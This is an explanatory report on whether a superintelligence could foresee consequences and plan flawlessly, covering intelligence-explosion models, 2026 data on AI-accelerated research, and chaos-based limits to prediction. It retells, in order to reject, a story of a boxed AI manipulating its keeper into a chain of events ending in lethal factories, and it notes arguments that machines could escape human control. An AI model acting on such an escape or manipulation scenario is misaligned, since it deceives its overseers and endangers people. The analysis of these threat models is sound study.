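# Could a superintelligence plan without error and foresee the consequences? The singularity claim and the limits of prediction

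## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines smarter than people change the world so fast that people can no longer predict what follows. Some popular accounts also suppose that such a machine could work out the consequences of every act and so plan without mistakes. Neither idea implies the other, though people easily confuse them because both are about prediction and involve minds beyond human understanding.

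### Singularity and superintelligence

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called this feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and declined to guess what principles the later ones would devise.

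Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present sense. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described a point at which "our models must be discarded", which Vinge expected between 2005 and 2030. As an illustration, Vinge described fellow novelists who tried in earnest to extrapolate technology and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". This wall is a limit on human foresight. Vinge did argue that machines would think ahead faster than people do. Animals adapt only as quickly as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads, and machines would run such simulations far faster still. This argument is about the speed of the simulations and doesn't show that they would be correct.

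A third version comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extends exponential trends in computing and other technologies and, according to the discussion site LessWrong, dates the singularity to 2045. Yudkowsky (2007), an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that the three versions conflict once each is stated strongly. Kurzweil's version requires smooth curves that people can project decades ahead. In Vinge's version, the future after smarter-than-human minds appear is "absolutely unpredictable", because anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (A spectator who cannot predict the next move can still sensibly bet on Deep Blue to win, so even this unpredictability has limits.) In Good's version, progress runs ahead of the old curves. The three versions differ on what humans can foresee,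 and none includes the claim that the machine foresees everything.

"Superintelligence" is the current word for what Good called ultraintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it standard with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. From here on, this report uses the word in a similar sense, for a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work but is still bound by physical law. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses a more generous definition to study the limits of prediction. Its machine can have arbitrarily high cognitive ability and any amount of computing power and memory, subject only to the laws of physics, so any limit that applies to it also applies to weaker machines.

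### The claim of perfect foresight

The classic description of total foresight dates from 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all this data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past.

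Laplace did not expect anyone to build this intelligence. His essay is about probability, which people need because they lack the intelligence's abilities, and he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. His evidence that the world is regular enough to allow such a being came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comet of 1682 as a returning one, and Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it and forecast its 1759 passage round the Sun to within about a month. Laplace extended this regularity to everything, down to the path of a single molecule of air, which he said follows laws as certain as those of the planets. This last step is doubtful for forecasting, because a path can obey exact laws and still be chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless.

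In the modern version, the intelligence Laplace imagined is a machine with a goal. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, retells a story that circulates among people who worry about AI, in order to reject it. In the story, an advanced AI sealed in a box says something to the person keeping it there that makes them use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this reasoning "ridiculous" because something along the chain will interact with a chaotic system whose future no intelligence can predict.

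The strong claim is that a sufficiently intelligent machine could foresee even the most distant consequences of anything it might do, and could therefore choose and carry out plans that never go wrong.

Hardly anyone defends this claim in print. AI Impacts had found no written example of the tone-of-voice story and relied on what it called oral tradition. Heninger and Johnson, who also wrote the AI Impacts page, described a broader, often unstated assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. Explicit versions appear in casual writing. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI commented that, given enough computing power, a sufficiently intelligent AI would "simply create a perfect simulation" of any complex system and so predict its outcome perfectly.

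Prominent writers on AI risk do not make the strong claim. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) argued that superhuman machines could escape human control, but he also called it a "common mistake" to credit them with complete knowledge of the present and the future. His reasons were that omniscience would require measuring the exact current state of the world, which is physically impossible, and simulating, much faster than real time, a world that contains the machine itself and billions of human brains. Yudkowsky described the intelligence explosion as a rapid climb towards physical limits and did not suggest that the machine would pass them. The strong claim is therefore mostly a popular image and an unexamined assumption, and refuting it does not affect most of the serious arguments about AI risk.

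Those arguments depend on a different question, which is whether imperfect foresight would still give a machine a decisive advantage over people. Russell expected machines to look further ahead than humans and more accurately, and doubted that humans predict anywhere near as well as physics allows. A reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson complained that they had merged the two questions. The reader agreed that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but still saw ample headroom, the gap between human performance on a task and the best possible performance. The reader's example was an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, all working together and each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Such a system could outperform any human institution and still be unable to predict the weather three months ahead.

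### What a flawless plan would require

Flawless planning breaks down into five requirements, and the tone-of-voice story shows how much each one asks.

1. **Knowing the present state.** The AI would need the condition of the listener's brain, of the next person's brain, and of everything else that will touch the chain of events.
2. **Knowing the laws.** It would need to know how brains, companies and laboratory equipment respond, including in circumstances that nobody has yet observed.
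3. **Computing the consequences.** The calculation has to finish before the events do.
4. **Finding the best plan.** Tracing the effects of one remark is not enough. The AI has to search an enormous number of possible remarks for the one that leads to the factories.
5. **Carrying it out.** The remark has to come across as intended, everyone further down the chain has to play their part, and nothing from outside may interfere.

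Laplace's intelligence meets the first three requirements and doesn't need the other two, because it only observes. A planner has to act in the world it predicts, and failing to meet any of the five is enough to spoil its plan.

The story is also demanding because the AI gets only one move. Prediction means stating what will happen, or how likely it is. Planning means choosing acts in advance by comparing their predicted results. Control means bringing a system to a wanted state and holding it there, usually through feedback control, which involves repeatedly observing the system and correcting its course. AI Impacts used pinball to show that control can be possible where planning is not. If the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, no player, however intelligent, can plan the next shot, because the motion is chaotic. A machine could still beat a human player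 by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it stays out of the most chaotic parts of the table. This kind of control still requires prediction, but only of where the ball will be a fraction of a second from now. The AI in the story cannot observe the results and correct its course, so its forecast has to hold to the end.

"Without mistakes" can also mean either that every choice turns out well or that every choice is the best one given what is known. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a bet on the next toss pays $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The bet is worth 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $10 = $4 on average, so a person who knows only the 70% figure, and can afford the stake, should take it. That person will still lose three times in ten on average, despite having reasoned correctly. A perfect plan would refuse the bet on exactly those tosses. The best plan given what is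 known is to accept every time, and a bettor who follows it for ten tosses has about a 97% chance of losing at least once.

Under careful definitions of rationality, a rational agent chooses the best plan given what it knows. Good cited a "principle of rationality", the recommendation to maximise expected utility, and added that a reasoner must also allow for the time and effort of handling information, including theorising. Russell called machines intelligent to the extent that their actions "can be expected to achieve their objectives". A superintelligence might come very close to this standard and rarely make an error of reasoning, but some of its plans would still fail because the best plan given what is known can turn out badly.

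### Two parts of forecast error

Part of a forecaster's error comes from poor use of the available information, and part would remain however well the forecaster used it. A standard result in information theory separates the two exactly. It uses a scoring rule called log loss: the penalty for a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave the true outcome 100% scores zero, and lower scores are better. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, wrote the result as

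expected log loss = H(Y | I) + E[D(p ‖ q)]

Here Y is the outcome, I is the information available, p is the true probability distribution of Y given that information, and q is the forecast. The conditional entropy, H(Y | I), is the irreducible error, meaning the uncertainty that remains for someone who uses the information perfectly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q), is the extra penalty for forecasting q when the truth is p, and E averages that penalty over the situations the forecaster may face. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the true distribution. The formula follows because −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q), and averaging each part over the true distribution of situations and outcomes gives the two terms.

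Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. A forecaster who gives heads a 70% chance has an expected loss of −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or 0.881 bits per toss. A forecaster who gives heads a 90% chance has an expected loss of −0.7 log₂ 0.9 − 0.3 log₂ 0.1, or 1.103 bits per toss.

| Forecast of heads | Irreducible error (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Expected log loss (bits) |
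|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 90% | 0.881 | 0.222 | 1.103 |
| 50% | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.000 |

The forecaster who says 90% leans in the right direction but still does worse than one who says 50%. Better reasoning could bring either of them down to 0.881, but no reasoning from the same information could go lower, because the divergence is then already zero.

New observations can lower the irreducible error, although better reasoning cannot. Suppose that half the tosses leave the hand spinning slowly and land heads 90% of the time, while the other half spin fast and land heads 50% of the time. The coin still lands heads 70% of the time overall. A forecaster who can see the spin, for example with a camera, faces an irreducible error of 0.469 bits on the slow tosses and 1 bit on the fast ones, an average of 0.734. "Irreducible" therefore always means irreducible given the information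 a forecaster has.

Intelligence can help a forecaster get information. A cleverer forecaster might think of filming the coin's spin, but somebody still has to set up the camera and wait for the toss. Russell made the same point about medicine. To learn whether a drug cures a certain cancer in an animal, a scientist, human or machine, must either inject the animal and wait several weeks or run a simulation. An accurate enough simulation needs biological knowledge that is partly missing and that only further experiments can supply. A machine would still have to run those experiments, though it could run vast numbers of them in parallel.

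The floor also depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. Catt showed that the most any method can gain over a forecaster who knows only the long-run frequencies equals the mutual information between the outcome and the available data, which measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the outcome. In many processes this shrinks towards zero as the forecast reaches further ahead, though not always steadily. A seasonal series, for example, may be easier to predict twelve months ahead than nine. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast can reach before it is no better than a long-run average or base rate. Laplace's intelligence has no prediction horizon, because both terms of the equation are zero at every distance. The strong claim requires both terms to be zero for a machine too, but greater intelligence, applied to the information the machine already has, can remove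 only the divergence.

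## Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

How much of the divergence a machine could remove depends on how capable it becomes. The main reason to expect capability to grow enormously in a short time is the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that Good described in 1965. For decades people could argue about it only in the abstract, but AI companies now use their own systems for much of their research, so economists have begun to estimate how strong the loop is.

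### Good's argument

Good's reasoning has four steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, and so a better one than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is stronger than it looks. People designed the first machine, so it is no better than the best that people can design, and anything that far surpasses people at design should be able to design a better one. This might not hold if the first machine is already close to the best possible one, or if its makers succeeded more because of huge amounts of computing power than because of skill in design.

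Step 4 is weaker. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor 150, the next 175, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the scores never pass 200. Each step could also take longer than the last. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of models, that it may not if improvements become harder to find or the process runs short of some input. Yudkowsky had earlier put the question in similar terms, asking what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its abilities in improving itself.

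### The loop in AI research

Good's argument required a machine that beat people at everything, but the modern version needs only AI that can do AI research as well as people can. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has developed this version in several papers. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves software from loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more chip factories. The software loop would probably be the quickest because it needs no new hardware. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether fully automating AI research would set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimated how far such an explosion would go.

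These models describe growth in software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled between nine and ten times in seven years. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the simplest form of the model assumes that research effort then doubles as well.

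Everything now depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. By then the workforce is twice as large, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

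2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling's length, relative to the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
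|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months | 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 60 months | infinite |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months | infinite |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite on a particular date. Actual efficiency cannot become infinite, and the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to. The formula is meant to describe growth before some limit takes over. Davidson and Houlden therefore added the distance to the limits of software efficiency to their model, along with the initial speed-up from automation and the losses when many researchers work in parallel and duplicate one another's efforts. They thought there was about a 60% chance that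 the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

Ord found another obstacle to the infinite version. The formula treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. It does shrink fast enough in an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In this model, AIs doing the research double computer speeds in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years they have made infinitely many doublings. But if a cycle can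 never take less than a week, at most about 200 cycles fit into four years and the result is finite.

Generation times can range from seconds for rewriting the software tools around a model, to months for improving the method used in a model's main training, to decades for building a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The very short loops leave most of the system unchanged, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly. Ord thinks the most likely intelligence explosion would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle into exponential growth at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. That could still be dangerously fast, since making research ten times as fast would alone bring a decade's worth of progress each year.

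The value of r is uncertain, and the available data are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown. Under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and inputs to be roughly tripling each year, which makes r about 1, the dividing line between the two outcomes. The other estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models, through 2.5-fold for the largest ones, to tenfold. If inputs triple each year, these give r values of 0.37, 0.83 and 2.1. The estimates do not all measure the same thing, and research inputs may now be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems rose 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower r.

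### Objections and replies

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that an intelligence explosion would require AI's abilities to keep growing at an accelerating rate until they had multiplied many times over, and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim. He also pointed out that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Economic evidence supports this, as Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research.

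The r model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, though. At r = 1.2, every doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but progress still accelerates because the workforce also doubles each time. The workforce grows this way because better AI software can do AI research, whereas a better tractor can't do agricultural research. Past industries therefore show that research gets harder, but not whether a workforce that grows with its own discoveries could grow fast enough to make up for this.

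Thorstad also argued that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in ability. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while their hardware improved exponentially. A good reply, found in Ord's paper, is that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. The same record therefore looks linear in points and exponential in odds, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence for deciding which description is right. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it equally weakens any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially.

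François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a different case in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to some environment and that most human ability lies outside the brain, in tools, books and institutions. Since no single brain produced human technology, he thought no single brain, human or artificial, could redesign itself into something vastly greater. Science as a whole improves itself by producing tools for more science, but in his view its progress had been roughly steady even though the number of scientists and their resources had grown exponentially.

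The point about single brains has less force against the modern argument. An AI company's systems start with much of humanity's written knowledge, use the company's tools and can run as many thousands of copies, so what improves is closer to a whole research organisation than to a single brain. The science example has the same weakness as the farming example, because a scientific discovery does not produce new scientists within months. Chollet's point about environments is harder to answer. A machine that has learnt from text and computer tasks may lack skills that come only from other kinds of experience, which faster software research does not supply.

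The objection researchers have studied most closely is that limited computing power would slow self-improvement. Developers find out which ideas work largely by training models and comparing them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into the final training of models. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

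In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, using changes in the relative cost of the two at leading AI companies. Their answer depended on how large useful experiments have to be. If experiments can stay small, extra researchers can largely make up for the shortage. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a shortage of either researchers or chips holds back the whole effort. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

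Developers can get around a shortage of chips with better software, which reduces the computing power each experiment needs, or with better researchers, who choose experiments that teach them more. However, small experiments might miss part of the benefit of better software, because Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software improves faster at large scales than at small ones.

Even a strong self-improvement loop can stall if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each take half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total computing needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on the improved process will save almost no more computing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

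Revenue from better AI could pay for more chips, which would relieve the shortage of computing power and start a wider economic feedback loop. This loop would be slower than the one in software because factories, power stations and data centres take time to build.

### What the 2026 measurements show

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI doing AI research. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching over training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of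 AI a day.

By September, OpenAI was getting about three days of work from AI agents for every day a human researcher worked, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Most of this work was coding, testing, repairs and monitoring, and very little was high-level planning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

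Days of agent work are therefore a poor measure of progress. They measure the effort that goes into research, but a self-improvement loop depends on that research producing better AI. Even when AI contributes a lot, the pace of progress can stay the same if the remaining problems are getting harder.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r at about 1, research output has to double over those 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself, or about 15% more research productivity per point.

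Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency multiplies research output by only about 1.5. If AI companies stopped adding people and chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. The companies have kept adding both, which helps explain why progress has continued without a self-sustaining loop.

The 9% figure is shaky because it relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. In one survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Engineers there also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. All these numbers are hard to interpret, but the trend is upwards, and Cunningham and colleagues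 do not rule out that the loop will pass the threshold soon.

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), who expects very fast AI progress in any case, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. This gap suggests that nobody yet has a reliable measurement of how much improvements in AI speed up research. Two members of Cunningham's group, in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

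A few months of better data would not settle the matter either. Ord showed that whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on how the self-improvement loop behaves at every higher level of capability, so a period of accelerating growth can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Even if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, capability could still remain finite at every date.

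Davidson and Houlden thought a large software intelligence explosion was more likely than not once AI had fully automated AI research. Naam saw no evidence that a sudden one would come soon, but conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Another uncertainty is how far success in mathematics and programming carries over to other work. A computer can check a proof or time a program, which gives an AI system quick, clear feedback, but much other work has no such test. The pace of improvement will also depend on what people choose to allow. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped AI companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

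As of late 2026, the evidence makes a sudden intelligence explosion a serious possibility, though nobody has shown that one is under way. AI already helps to improve AI, and this feedback loop seems to be getting stronger, but by the best published estimate it is still too weak to sustain itself.

### What an explosion would supply

A successful intelligence explosion would give a forecaster more thinking per chip, and probably more chips later. The forecaster could run larger simulations, compare far more plans and find patterns in existing data that people have missed. It could build better models of how things work wherever the necessary evidence already exists. These gains would help with three of the five requirements for a flawless plan, which are knowing the laws, computing the consequences and finding the best plan. They would also shrink the divergence, the part of forecast error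 that comes from using information badly.

How widely the gains would spread is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could become superhuman at making algorithms efficient while improving much more slowly at tasks where training data are scarce or success is hard to check. Predicting the effects of a new law is one such task, because the results take years to appear and nobody can observe how the same country would have fared without the law.

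An intelligence explosion would not by itself supply new measurements of the world, so the irreducible error would remain. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data among the things that could stop AI from improving. Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It would still have to do experiments, and some predictions could remain intractable however much it reasoned.

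Slow experiments, like the animal trial in Russell's example, also limit the gains from fast thinking. Suppose a research project has ten rounds, each with one month of thought followed by a three-month experiment, and each experiment depends on the result of the one before. People would finish it in 40 months. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need 30 months, unless it found a design that needed fewer or shorter experiments.

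## How chaos limits prediction

A very capable machine could still build better instruments and take new measurements with them. In a chaotic system, these measurements would improve predictions surprisingly little, because small errors grow exponentially.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster knows a system's laws exactly but measures its starting state with a small error, d₀. If the system is chaotic, the error after time t is roughly

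d(t) = d₀ e^(Lt)

Here L is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. The forecast fails once the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, D. Setting d(t) equal to D and solving for the time gives

T = (1/L) ln(D/d₀)

If D is about as large as the system's normal range of variation, T is the prediction horizon.

The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so making a measurement ten times as precise always adds the same amount of time, ln(10)/L or about 2.3/L. The twentieth decimal place adds no more time than the first, though it is far harder to measure. Doubling the horizon takes twice as many decimal places. If a starting error of one part in 100,000 of the tolerance allows a one-week forecast, a two-week forecast needs one part in ten billion.

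Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, tested this on a very simple chaotic system:

x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9

Guinn treated x as the position of an object in metres and each step as one second. From a start at 0.5, the object moves to −1.65, then 0.82, −1.22 and −0.40, and never settles into a repeating pattern. Because each step squares x, a small error d in x becomes an error of about 2xd in the next value. Each step therefore multiplies the error by about twice the object's distance from zero. The first five multipliers are 1.0, 3.3, 1.6, 2.4 and 0.8. The error shrinks on the fifth step but is still about 11 times its original size.

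To find the horizon, Guinn started the object from two very slightly different positions and recorded when the predicted and actual values differed by more than 50%.

| Starting error | Horizon | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (one angstrom, about the width of an atom) | 49 seconds | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ m | 74 seconds | 1.5 times |
| About 10⁻³⁵ m (the Planck length) | about 154 seconds | 3.14 times |

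Guinn took the Planck length as the smallest distance any measurement could resolve. We can calculate the Lyapunov exponent, L, from these figures. Making the measurement a million times as precise added 25 seconds of prediction, so L is ln(10⁶)/25, or about 0.55 per second. Going from an angstrom to the Planck length added about 105 seconds, and ln(10²⁵)/105 is also about 0.55. Errors therefore grow by about 73% a second on average, and each extra decimal place of precision adds roughly four seconds.

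Guinn ran a similar experiment on the three-body problem, in which three objects move under one another's gravity. The horizon was 1,865 seconds with an error of one angstrom and 10,394 seconds with an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, or 5.6 times as long. Each extra decimal place added about 340 seconds. This is a better measure of how much precision helps than the multiples of 3.14 and 5.6, which depend on how far the first forecast reached.

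The physics review *Predictability* gives two reasons why the formula is only an approximation. L is a long-run average, so errors can grow faster or slower than L over any particular stretch. L also describes the growth of extremely small errors, while real forecasts start with errors of a definite size. The second reason matters most in turbulent fluids, where small errors grow faster than large ones, as calculations in *Predictability in the large* show. Extra precision there extends the forecast even less than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that the forecaster's equations are exactly right, but errors in the equations can grow just as measurement errors do.

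### Pinball and the floor on precision

Heninger (2023) applied the same reasoning to a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is round, the ball hits it where the surface is tilted by an angle of at least d/R from the predicted one, where R is the disk's radius. The bounce doubles this angle, so after crossing a gap of length g, the ball is at least 2gd/R from its predicted path. With a 5 cm gap and a 2 cm radius, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm. The ball could then miss a disk it was predicted to hit in the centre.

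Heninger concluded that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, arguing that nobody can place or measure a pinball more precisely than the width of an atom. The argument relied on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. This limit is too pessimistic for something as heavy as a pinball. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that the smallest error quantum mechanics allows for colliding billiard balls is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, two million times smaller than an atom. With that starting error, Heninger's pinball would become unpredictable after about 21 bounces, only nine more than Heninger estimated.

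Albrecht and Phillips also calculated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty makes it unclear which object will be hit next. The number was 8 for billiard balls that travel a metre between collisions, 25 for bumper cars, and less than one for molecules in air and water. Even a perfect instrument therefore could not supply the data needed to follow individual molecules in a glass of water.

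They went further and argued that quantum uncertainty explains all practical randomness, including a coin toss. They traced the timing error of human nerves, about a millisecond, to the random motion of molecules. In their example, this error changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to make the result unpredictable. But quantum uncertainty limits a forecast only when something amplifies it enough, and their figures imply a coin that spins more than 600 times a second. A coin tossed by hand spins perhaps a few dozen times a second, so the same timing error would change its rotation by only a few hundredths of a turn.

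Philosophers also disagree about whether such amplification would make the large-scale world truly random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), the answer depends partly on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and friction can damp a quantum disturbance before it grows. The dispute makes little difference to a forecaster, because the uncertainty principle limits what anyone can measure even if the laws are deterministic.

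Heat usually limits prediction more than quantum mechanics does. The atoms in the ball and the disks are always vibrating, and a perfect forecast would have to include their motion. In *Chaos in Humans* (2023), AI Impacts argued that even a superintelligence could not track this motion, because it could then act as Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches individual gas molecules and sorts the fast ones from the slow ones. The sorting would create a temperature difference without any work, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. The usual solution to this puzzle is that the demon must spend energy to erase its records. The second law therefore allows such tracking but makes it require energy. An everyday object has trillions of trillions of atoms that constantly change direction, so tracking them would still take far too much energy to be practical.

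One perfect measurement would not be enough to predict a system's future, because new disturbances keep arriving from outside. LuValle (2024), in *Chaotic uncertainty and statistical inference for natural chaotic systems*, argues that in open systems such as the climate, outside changes and measurement errors mix with the chaos so thoroughly that nobody can reliably reconstruct the system's past path, let alone predict its future.

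### What remains predictable

Chaos rules out only some predictions. In Guinn's example, a forecaster can know from a very rough measurement that x will always stay between −2 and 2. Long-run frequencies can also be predictable. If the rule is x² − 2 instead of x² − 1.9, mathematicians know the frequencies exactly. For example, from almost any starting point between −2 and 2, x spends one third of its time between −1 and 1. A forecaster who has lost track of x can therefore still correctly give it a one-third probability of being in that range.

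Coarse-graining, which means describing a system by averages or large-scale features rather than fine detail, often works for the same reason. Nobody can follow a single air molecule through many collisions, but the temperature and pressure of the air in a sealed room are easy to predict. The chaotic motion of the molecules therefore doesn't hinder a planner who needs only the temperature.

The philosophical paper *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2013) argues that in a chaotic system, all events far enough in the past become almost irrelevant to the probability of any later event. A forecaster looking beyond the horizon therefore has only the long-run frequencies to use.

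Some chaotic systems do not even have stable frequencies. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson described two ways this can happen. In non-stationary chaos, the frequencies change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into several different kinds of behaviour depending on its starting state, so a tiny error can lead a forecaster to expect the wrong kind. Sommerer showed in *The End of Classical Determinism* that this can happen even in simple systems. A few patterns may remain predictable. In a turbulent fluid, for instance, forecasters can still predict how energy divides between large and small swirls. Heninger and Johnson accepted that a superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed.

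Existing forecasts of fairly simple chaotic systems may also be far from the limit that chaos sets. *Large-scale statistical forecasting models reassess the unpredictability of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 such systems. A later version, *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023), reported that large general-purpose models beat physics-based ones at both short and long range when they had enough data. The accuracy of the best models was only weakly related to how chaotic a system was. The amount of data and model size seemed to matter more.

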